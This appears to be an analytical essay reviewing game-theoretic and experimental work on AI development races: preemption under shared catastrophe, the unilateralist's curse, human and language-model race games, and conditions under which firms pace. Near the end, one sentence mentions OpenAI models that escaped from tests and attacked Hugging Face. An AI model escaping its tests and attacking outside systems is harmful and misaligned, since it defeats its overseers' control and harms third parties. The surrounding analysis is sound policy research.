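Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. Being first beats being second whenever πV is greater than I. But deploying has a positive expected value only when πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region":

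I/π < V < (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, a disaster costs each side 1,000, and the chance that AGI causes no disaster (π) is 80%. Deploying first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and coming second is worth −200. A state that is sure its rival is about to deploy will therefore go first, even though both would get zero if neither deployed. Doubling the cost of disaster changes the payoffs to −330 and −400, so going first is still better by 70.

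Shared disaster thus removes the usual reason to wait, because a state that holds back in Tan's race still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails. In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a state that does not attack can hope to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

However, the argument holds only if the rival will deploy when given the chance. In the example, a state that knew its rival would wait would get 0 by waiting too and −130 by deploying. If both try to deploy, and each has an even chance of being first and bearing the burden of doing so, each expects −165. These payoffs form a stag hunt. Holding back is better if a state thinks there is more than a 21% chance that its rival will hold back, and if the disaster would be twice as harmful, a 10% chance is enough. A worse disaster therefore makes restraint easier for a state that is unsure what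 its rival will do, though not for one that is certain of being pre-empted.

Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues found restraint to be stable when the shared danger is large enough. He answers that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore about what rivals believe, and if each side saw evidence that the other had slowed down, Abraham and colleagues' model could fit their situation better than Tan's.

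Tan adds that each state may think itself more careful than its rival, which strengthens the motive to race. If a state puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, then by its own estimate deploying first cuts the risk of disaster by five percentage points. In the example this is worth 50, and raises the advantage of going first from 70 to 120. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people who fear catastrophe most can have the strongest reason to race. He sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

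The result also depends on how much the winner takes. If the second state receives a share of AGI's value, it loses less by coming second. But with the numbers above, the suicide region disappears only when that share reaches about 49%, which would be hard to negotiate in any agreement to share the technology.

### The danger of being slightly behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when the two best teams are close. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper on international races for risky technologies, found that a state some way behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up.

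In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which again stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1. A state that is behind can compete immediately only by deploying technology it barely understands. In one illustration, each such attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster, while a state that has caught up can deploy something equally powerful at a 1% risk.

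The laggard's behavior depends on its enmity toward the leader and on how well its inferior technology works. If either is low, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it later catches up and both sides deploy. If both are high, it gambles, and catching up reduces the danger. The leader may also take more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The danger is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that cutting corners would give it almost no chance.

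The two models reach different conclusions about ties because they treat knowledge differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes precautions loses ground however much it knows. In the later model, a state that catches up also gains the understanding that makes deployment safer, so it has less need to take risks.

A policy that widens the gap, such as American limits on chip exports to China, would therefore lower the risk if the laggard lost all hope of winning, but raise it if the laggard kept a real chance and became more hostile. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule from this and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

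### How large the leads are

All this matters for AI only if leads last long enough to be useful. The table below shows Epoch AI's scores for the end of 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last column converts the scores into time using Epoch AI's finding that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Developer | Score of best model | Uncertainty range | Months behind Google |
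|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 149.9 | 146.6–152.6 | 3.5 |
| xAI | 147.4 | 144.6–150.0 | 5.6 |
| Alibaba (best Chinese model) | 145.3 | 139.5–152.5 | 7.5 |

The leading companies have since replaced these models, so the table is a better guide to the usual size of the gaps than to the current order. The ranges for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, which leaves some doubt about who was ahead. By the central scores, first place changed hands three times between September 2024 and November 2025, from OpenAI to Google, back to OpenAI, and then to Google again. None of those leads compounded for long enough to shut out the other companies.

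Fast imitation is one reason. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published its own, R1. R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September, and o1, released in December. It was 130 days behind when compared with the weaker model and 34 days behind when compared with the stronger. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to each side's models and compare those.

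Percentage estimates of the lead are even less steady. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The estimate fell by a third in a month, after a strong release or two, so it is a poor guide to lasting advantage.

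These figures also describe a race in which nobody slows down. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that pacing depends on what the gap would be if American companies did slow down. It divides Chinese capability into what is homegrown and what is derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and other channels. A slower leader would give its followers less to copy, so they might not close a seven-month gap in seven months.

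Slow adoption is another reason to doubt that small leads are decisive. Stafford and colleagues point out that a new weapon can fail because an army integrates it badly or because political leaders underestimate their opponents' resolve. If an army needs three years to bring a system into service, a four-month lead in the underlying model is small by comparison. AI has also advanced unevenly. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Caixin Global cites a success rate of only 12% for robots on real-world tasks.

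This objection is much weaker for AI research itself. A developer can use a new model on its own code as soon as training ends, without persuading customers or the military to adopt it. It also doesn't have to release the model. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one includes models the company had not released, so public rankings may understate leads.

When the frontier advances faster, a lead of the same number of months also represents more progress. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would have taken almost seven months. If this rough comparison is right, a four-month lead now contains about 70% more progress than it did in 2025, and a rival can stay four months behind while the gap in points between its models and the leader's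 grows.

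## Different incentives and different tolerance for risk

In most of the models so far, developers have the same goals and differ only in skill or in how far ahead they are. Real companies and governments also differ in what they want and fear, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. A delay that suits one party may not suit another, and if the party that gains least from it refuses, that may spoil the delay for the rest.

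Suppose a company, a government and an open-weight developer are thinking of waiting a year, which would remove some risk of disaster if all three did it. Waiting is worthwhile for each of them if

risk removed × harm it would bear > gain from being first × share of that gain lost by waiting

The numbers below are invented, and the risk is each party's own estimate.

| | Gain from being first | Share lost by waiting | Cost of waiting | Risk removed | Harm it would bear | Benefit of waiting |
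|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Government | 400 | 10% | 40 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Open-weight developer | 50 | 40% | 20 | 2% | 300 | 6 |

The company and the government each expect to gain 10 by waiting, but the open-weight developer expects to lose 14, so it refuses. Three parties identical to the company would all have agreed. The company and the open-weight developer have the same risk tolerance, since either would accept up to about a 7% chance of losing 300 to avoid losing 20 by waiting. They disagree only because the company thinks the risk is 10% and the developer thinks it is 2%.

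Differences also make a bargain possible. The company and the government together gain 20, so they could pay the open-weight developer 14 to wait and still benefit. But if the parties expect such payments, each has a reason to understate its fears so that it receives money instead of paying it.

### Gains, fears, losses and deadlines

An actor gains most from being first if it expects the winner to dominate the loser. The White House plan quoted earlier calls winning imperative. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models and also sells cloud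 computing, so it can profit from a popular model even if it isn't the best. A company that charges for access to a closed model depends more on being ahead.

Some company heads also value leading for the good they could do with it. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Altman has presented American-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Neither gain is worth anything to a rival, so companies cannot simply agree to split it.

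Estimates of the danger vary widely even among experts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, although he considers the risk from current models low. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Governments have to choose among these estimates, and Washington and Beijing may choose differently. Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published, so open-weight developers seem to think either that the danger from their models is low or that the benefits of openness outweigh it.

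A disaster would also harm some actors more than others. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk warnings fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The listed risks include a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, so Anthropic expects its rivals' failures to hurt it too. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of it.

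A government bears more of the harm than a firm does, because the victims include its own citizens, but it has less reason to count harm abroad. In the two-state race of *Strategic Preemption*, each state loses D in a disaster, 2D in total, so even a state that fully counts its own losses deploys too soon. Tan calculates that making whichever state deploys liable for 2D would remove the "suicide region", in which states race at an expected loss. He argues that the threat of liability would still deter states even though no court could collect after an extinction, because the same failures also cause smaller disasters.

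Open-weight developers can pass much of the legal risk on to their users. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many of Alibaba's Qwen models, disclaims liability for damage as far as the law allows. This matters most for medium-sized disasters, such as a wave of cyberattacks, because the worst disasters would harm the developer as much as anyone else.

How long an actor can wait depends largely on who pays for its work and when they want results. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compares two releases from September. Anthropic, which was about to publish its prospectus, advertised new models whose safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. OpenAI was further from a share sale and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. The contrast is only weak evidence that investors make companies impatient,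 because fewer interruptions may just mean fewer false alarms.

Governments can fund a project through years of losses, but an American president may want results within a four-year term. Open-weight developers also differ in how well they can withstand a delay. Alibaba has income from other businesses, while a start-up like Moonshot has only its models.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), discussed in *Strategic Preemption*, find that people who face a higher existential risk give less weight to the future and so invest less in reducing that risk. An actor that fears AI may therefore be a worse partner in a long agreement than its fear would suggest.

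### The most optimistic estimate decides

Even if all these actors cared only about the common good, they would still have to estimate the risks, and some would get them wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse what happens when any one actor can take a step alone. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, so the planet cools anyway. The actor with the most optimistic estimate has decided for everyone, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

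Suppose a step is in fact harmful, and each of N actors has a probability p of mistakenly judging it to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5%, the chance is 40% for ten actors and 64% for twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the probability that an actor judges the step to be good, from the size of actors' errors. Each actor's estimate is the step's true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and has a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, about 16% of actors will judge the step to be good, and with four actors there is an even chance that at least one acts. As the group grows, the highest estimate gets further from the true value, even though the average becomes more accurate.

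The formula probably overstates the effect of AI developers' mistakes, because developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are not independent. If all twenty made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistake would be 5%, the same as for one developer. On the other hand, nobody in the model gains anything by acting. A developer that expects to profit from a release will proceed on a less favourable estimate of its safety.

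Fear of a rival can also lead a cautious person to act. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were likely to build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. An AI developer may likewise release a system it thinks is dangerous because it believes somebody else is about to release one.

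### Remedies, and what they would block

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. One way to do this is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous.

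An actor can also correct its estimate of a step's value without talking to anyone. If it alone wants to go ahead, the others' restraint is evidence that it has made a mistake. Suppose good and bad steps are equally common and the typical error is as large as the typical value of a step. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each actor in a group of two should then proceed only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each actor in a group of four only if its estimate exceeds 1, instead of acting on any estimate above zero.

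Actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an agreed procedure or a majority vote. If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority are wrong is about three in a million. American microbiologists followed this approach in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the following February.

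Bostrom and colleagues raise two difficulties that are particularly awkward for AI. Obeying national law only shifts the unilateralist's curse to governments, because the most optimistic government will permit what the others forbid. It is also hard to decide who should vote. If only those able to take a step may vote on it, the vote excludes anyone who thought it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among frontier developers, for example, would exclude people who stayed out of the industry because they feared what it might build.

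The same logic can also block good actions. If each of ten parties can veto a good proposal and has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it, the proposal fails about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A treaty to slow AI that every party must ratify would have this problem, since the party with the lowest opinion of the treaty could block it.

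A rule against acting alone can also stop people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral acts mainly when they turn out well, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, this may be because people used to be too deferential for other reasons.

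Not everyone accepts this. A forum essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* complains that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, argues that groups are not inherently subject to the curse, because agents who know they are fallible already act less often. But in a race, a developer that becomes more cautious loses ground to any rival that does not.

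The principle is most convincing for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because waiting leaves the option open. It is much less convincing for employees who want to reveal that their company ignored a safety warning. They too would be acting alone, but their mistakes are easier to correct, and without their disclosures the other parties would have less evidence for their estimates.

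### Strangers in a race

The curse shows that a group can behave recklessly without having a reckless member. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for something similar in human behaviour. Their study, published in July 2026, paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player also earned an amount that depended on both choices:

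| Player's earnings per round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of a 60% race therefore had a 30% risk. Losers faced no such risk and kept their earnings from the rounds.

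The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. They planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups and expected the higher risk to make people more careful, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of the groups, but not in regressions that also account for the players' backgrounds.

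The prize may explain why the difference between 60% and 90% mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win. With a maximum of 90%, playing one Unsafe round carries a 10% risk of a setback and yields 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. With a maximum of 60%, the average is 103. Both groups therefore had almost the same incentive to take a small risk, although two players who always chose Unsafe would average about 27 units each in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

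Players' tolerance for risk did not explain their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

Rivals' behaviour was a better predictor of players' choices. Players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. This seems to be retaliation or self-defence, though some of the effect may come from pairs in which both players favoured Unsafe from the start. When the analysis accounts for such differences between pairs, the effect is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

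The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This result is only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounts for each player's opening move. By contrast, the analysis estimates that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to do so again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found the effects of rivals and of race position while exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so both effects need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

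The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so while it can show how people behave in a race, it can't show whether the race made them less careful than they would have been alone.

Companies and governments differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less careful. A company might be more careful because it has lawyers, a board and employees who can object, and because it can talk to its rivals, which the players could not do. But the players bore all their own losses, while a company imposes much of the harm on others, which should make it less careful. The experiment also removed most of the differences described above, since both players had the same prize, knew the same risk, bore their own losses and faced the same deadline. They chose Unsafe 56% of the time, which shows that a race can produce risky behaviour among similar people, but is not an estimate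 of how often a company would neglect safety with billions of dollars at stake.

### Language models in the same game

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game. In two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17% of the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. People chose it in 56%, GPT-5.4-nano in 54% and the three Gemini models in 73% to 83%.

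People differed from one another far more than separate runs of the same model. The researchers sorted the players' sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its races, and Claude Opus 5 used only two patterns across all its races.

Many of the models also reacted to different things than people did. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, and only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly shared this pattern among the models. Claude Opus 5 responded to the stated risk much as the researchers had expected people to, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

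Pham and colleagues gave models a short instruction saying that they represented an executive with a certain appetite for risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the models' Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For people, the risk preference measured by a gamble before the game made almost no difference to their choices. The two results are not really comparable, because the gamble measured an attitude that people already had, while the description told the model how to behave. But if a company gives an AI agent authority over decisions like these, the agent's risk tolerance may depend on a sentence in its instructions.

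The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose it steadily more often as competitors were added. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results don't show which of the theoretical models of competition described earlier is right. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). With the bolder descriptions, it was the leaders who took more risks, perhaps because players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to get in front.

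The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The larger models may have done better, but they were not given the same test, so their moves are weak evidence of strategy. Experiments with models also cannot replace experiments with people who run companies.

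### Are reckless actors the main problem?

The evidence above gives some reason to doubt the common view that a few reckless leaders are to blame for the race. Ordinary people can produce reckless results when they are in a race or make a series of honest mistakes, and in the experiment, participants' measured taste for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe. If the AI industry works like this, replacing its boldest leaders would achieve little, because their successors would face the same rivals.

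The formula for the unilateralist's curse shows when removing one actor would help. Take two groups of ten in which the average chance of taking a harmful step is 5%:

| Group of ten | Chance that someone acts | After the boldest actor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 5% chance | 40% | 37% |
| One has a 41% chance, the others 1% | 46% | 9% |

A group with the risk concentrated in one actor is only slightly more dangerous than a group with the risk spread evenly, and it is much easier to fix. Nobody knows which kind of group the AI industry resembles more. There is some reason to expect the uneven kind, because people choose whether to build AI, and those who fear it least have the least reason to stay away. The experiment cannot test this because the researchers assigned people to the race instead of letting them choose whether to enter.

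Some people who fear AI still help build it, however. Hubinger works at a frontier developer despite his estimate. According to City AM, his colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that AI developers think they may be building something that could wipe out humanity. He said commercial pressure was part of the reason companies carry on. People like this already know the danger, so another warning would probably change little. They need some assurance about what their competitors will do.

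Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordination is as difficult as people assume, and notes that four of the people in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. A small group is more likely to hold together. If four people make the decisions and each has a 5% chance of breaking away, there is a 19% chance that at least one does, compared with 64% for twenty people. But four people who share this fear are unusually alike in how they see the risk. A wider agreement would also need developers and governments that see less danger or have more to gain from being first, and these are the parties most likely to refuse.

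## When rivals hold back without being forced

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from these remarks and models two firms. Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed in September, works out when two profit-seeking firms will slow down without a government or contract forcing them to. The firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, rather than choosing once between slowing and racing.

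### The parts of the model

Each firm chooses how fast to raise its capability, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). Capability is easiest to count in years of full-speed progress, so a firm that spends a year at half speed gains half a year of capability. The safety threshold is the highest capability that is currently safe. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

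There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can occur at any time, at a yearly rate λ called the hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. The hazard is constant in the simplest version, but it can also rise with the distance above the threshold.

A firm's profit per year is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

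A year of full-speed progress therefore adds α to the growth of a firm's own profit and subtracts β from its rival's. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, meaning they keep to the threshold, it grows at g(α − β). The firms discount future profit at rate r.

### When both would rather slow down

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. A profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x). A hazard works like extra discounting, because it may end the stream at any time. In multiples of current annual profit, the two futures are worth

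Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when the expression under its line is no larger than the one for racing, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing from full speed to g. The discount rate no longer appears.

If α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25 a year, profits grow at 20% a year in a race and 10% under pacing, and the cutoff hazard is 10% a year.

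| Hazard when racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 6.7 |

If the risk of disaster is 5% a year, a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster eventually, and there is an even chance that this happens within 14 years. The firms still prefer to race, because at this discount rate a dollar of profit 14 years away is worth about three cents to them today.

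Patience matters more when the hazard starts at zero and grows as the race gets further ahead of safety work. For this case, the paper uses an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing would have the same value. If the hazard rises by 2.5 percentage points with each year of racing, the effective hazard is 11% at a discount rate of 25%, just above the cutoff. At a discount rate of 50% it is only 6%, because impatient firms give little weight to the dangerous later years.

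### What each firm will do on its own

The 10% cutoff comes from comparing two futures that the firms would share, but each firm controls only its own speed. Predicting their behaviour requires an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan alone. The main result covers plans that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold. The plans must also make sense from every position, including those in which one firm is ahead. This requires separate values for α and β, which are set here to 0.4 and 0.2.

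| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10% to 20% | Racing and pacing both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 20% | Only pacing |

The lower equilibrium cutoff equals the joint one, but it needs a separate argument. A firm that breaks away and races alone determines how far the frontier is above the threshold, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race. Its rival can be no further along than in a joint race, so the firm earns at least what it would in a joint race, whatever the rival does. At a hazard of 5%, breaking away guarantees the firm at least 10, against 6.7 for pacing, so lasting restraint is impossible. At 15%, breaking away sets off a race worth only 5, and the prospect of that race is enough to keep both firms pacing, which is worth 6.7.

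The upper cutoff comes from the case where a firm is ahead and at the threshold, and its rival will race regardless. If the firm slows to g, it escapes the hazard but loses (1 − g)α of profit growth. It would lose less if both firms slowed, because each would get back (1 − g)β from the other's restraint. Above the 20% cutoff, the leader gains by slowing for a while even without cooperation, so racing from every position no longer makes sense.

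### A problem of expectations

Between the cutoffs, a firm will race if it expects its rival to, but can hold back if it expects restraint. Both firms prefer mutual restraint, so there is no conflict of interest for a penalty to resolve. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes a similar situation, the stag hunt. Public statements might help by changing what each firm expects. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Schulman said he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

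UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to more caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In the middle region of the September model, the promise has to be conditional on the rival holding back too. An unconditional promise would backfire, because at a hazard of 15%, racing against a firm that will pace forever is worth 10, while pacing alongside it is worth 6.7.

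If one firm starts behind in the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds at the threshold while the follower races at full speed to catch up, and then both pace. The follower's speed adds no danger while it is below the threshold, and it shortens the leader's wait. But a follower that intends to keep racing behaves the same way until the two are level, so the leader cannot tell in time whether the follower will pace.

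The values below, calculated from the model's formulas, are what the leader risks on this at a hazard of 15%, in multiples of its current annual profit. The follower gains half a year of progress on the leader each year, so it needs two years to close each year of the lead.

| Leader's lead | Leader races | Leader waits, follower then paces | Leader waits, follower keeps racing |
|---|---|---|---|
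| 3 months | 5.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 years | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

In this model, a leader three months ahead should wait if it sees more than an 8% chance that the follower will hold back after catching up. A leader one year ahead needs that chance to be 39%, and one more than about two years ahead will race even if it trusts the follower completely. Small leads make the race most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but here a leader with a small lead gives up the least by waiting. It still loses that lead for good.

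The firms can also start too late. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to stop completely until safety catches up, and the hazard continues while they wait. At 15% a year, they will stop only if they are less than about eight months of progress above the threshold. Otherwise they keep racing, although they would have preferred pacing if they had started in time.

### Why faster safety work is not enough

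Faster safety progress lowers both equilibrium cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, they fall to 6% and 12%. A hazard of 15%, which was between the old cutoffs, is now above both, so pacing is the only equilibrium. The value of pacing rises from 6.7 to 9.1 because the firms can grow faster without danger.

Under a weaker definition of equilibrium, though, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety research progresses. Suppose two firms are level and each is certain that the other will always go at full speed. If one slows down, the frontier advances just as fast without it, so it faces the same risk and earns less. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing at any hazard and any g below 1. The upper cutoff excludes this outcome only because it depends on what a firm would do if it were ahead, when it could remove the danger by slowing down alone. Two real companies that stay level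 might never reach that position, and each could keep believing that its own restraint would achieve nothing. Safety research would then make pacing more valuable without giving either company a reason to expect it to happen.

### Models that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In an extension, a firm deploys each model a fixed time L after developing it, and its rival learns of the model only at deployment. Profits and danger depend only on deployed models. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap.

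Below the 10% cutoff, pacing fails at any delay, as before. At hazards of 20% and above it can survive any delay. In between there is a longest delay that it can withstand:

| Hazard | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |

The delays in the table depend on the invented values of α, β, g and r, but they show how quickly tolerance for secrecy disappears when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Joint racing remains an equilibrium, in the weaker sense just described, at every delay and hazard.

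Firms could therefore gain by agreeing to reveal their internal progress. The paper suggests using an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor, such as METR, with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and models. This would shorten L without forcing the developer to release anything.

The assumption that a model is harmless until deployment is doubtful, since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from tests. The fixed delay is also optimistic, because a developer that wanted to cheat could keep its best model for its own research and never deploy it. Its rivals might learn of the breach much later, if at all.

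### What a more realistic model would probably change

The September model assumes that the two firms are equally capable, agree about the hazard and know exactly where the threshold is. The calculations below relax these assumptions, so they go beyond what the paper proves. They are inferences from its formulas, supported in places by related models.

An uncertain threshold would make pacing less attractive, because firms that aimed for it would sometimes overshoot. If pacing still carried a hazard of 6% a year, its value would fall from 6.7 to 4.8, and both firms would now prefer to race even if racing carried a hazard of 15%. Racing has to be 10 percentage points more dangerous than pacing for firms to hold back. They could aim lower to leave a margin, but they would also have to agree on its size and give up some growth.

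More players would probably make pacing harder to reach, but still possible. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that observe each other perfectly will both stop by a certain point, and that the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm knows that the others will see it stop and can rely on one another in the same way, down to the last firm, which also prefers to stop. With more firms, each must rely on a longer chain of others. In the pacing model, as in the stag hunt, a firm needs confidence in all its rivals at once. The leader with a one-year lead, which needed 39% confidence, should wait if it is 90% sure of each of five independent rivals (59% for all five), but race if there are ten (35% for all ten).

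Unequal beliefs would be more damaging, as they are in the stag hunt. If one firm thinks the hazard is 15% and the other thinks it is 5%, the second will race because it values racing at 10 and pacing at 6.7. The first will then race too if they are level. Evidence about the danger would help here, unlike evidence about the rival's good faith.

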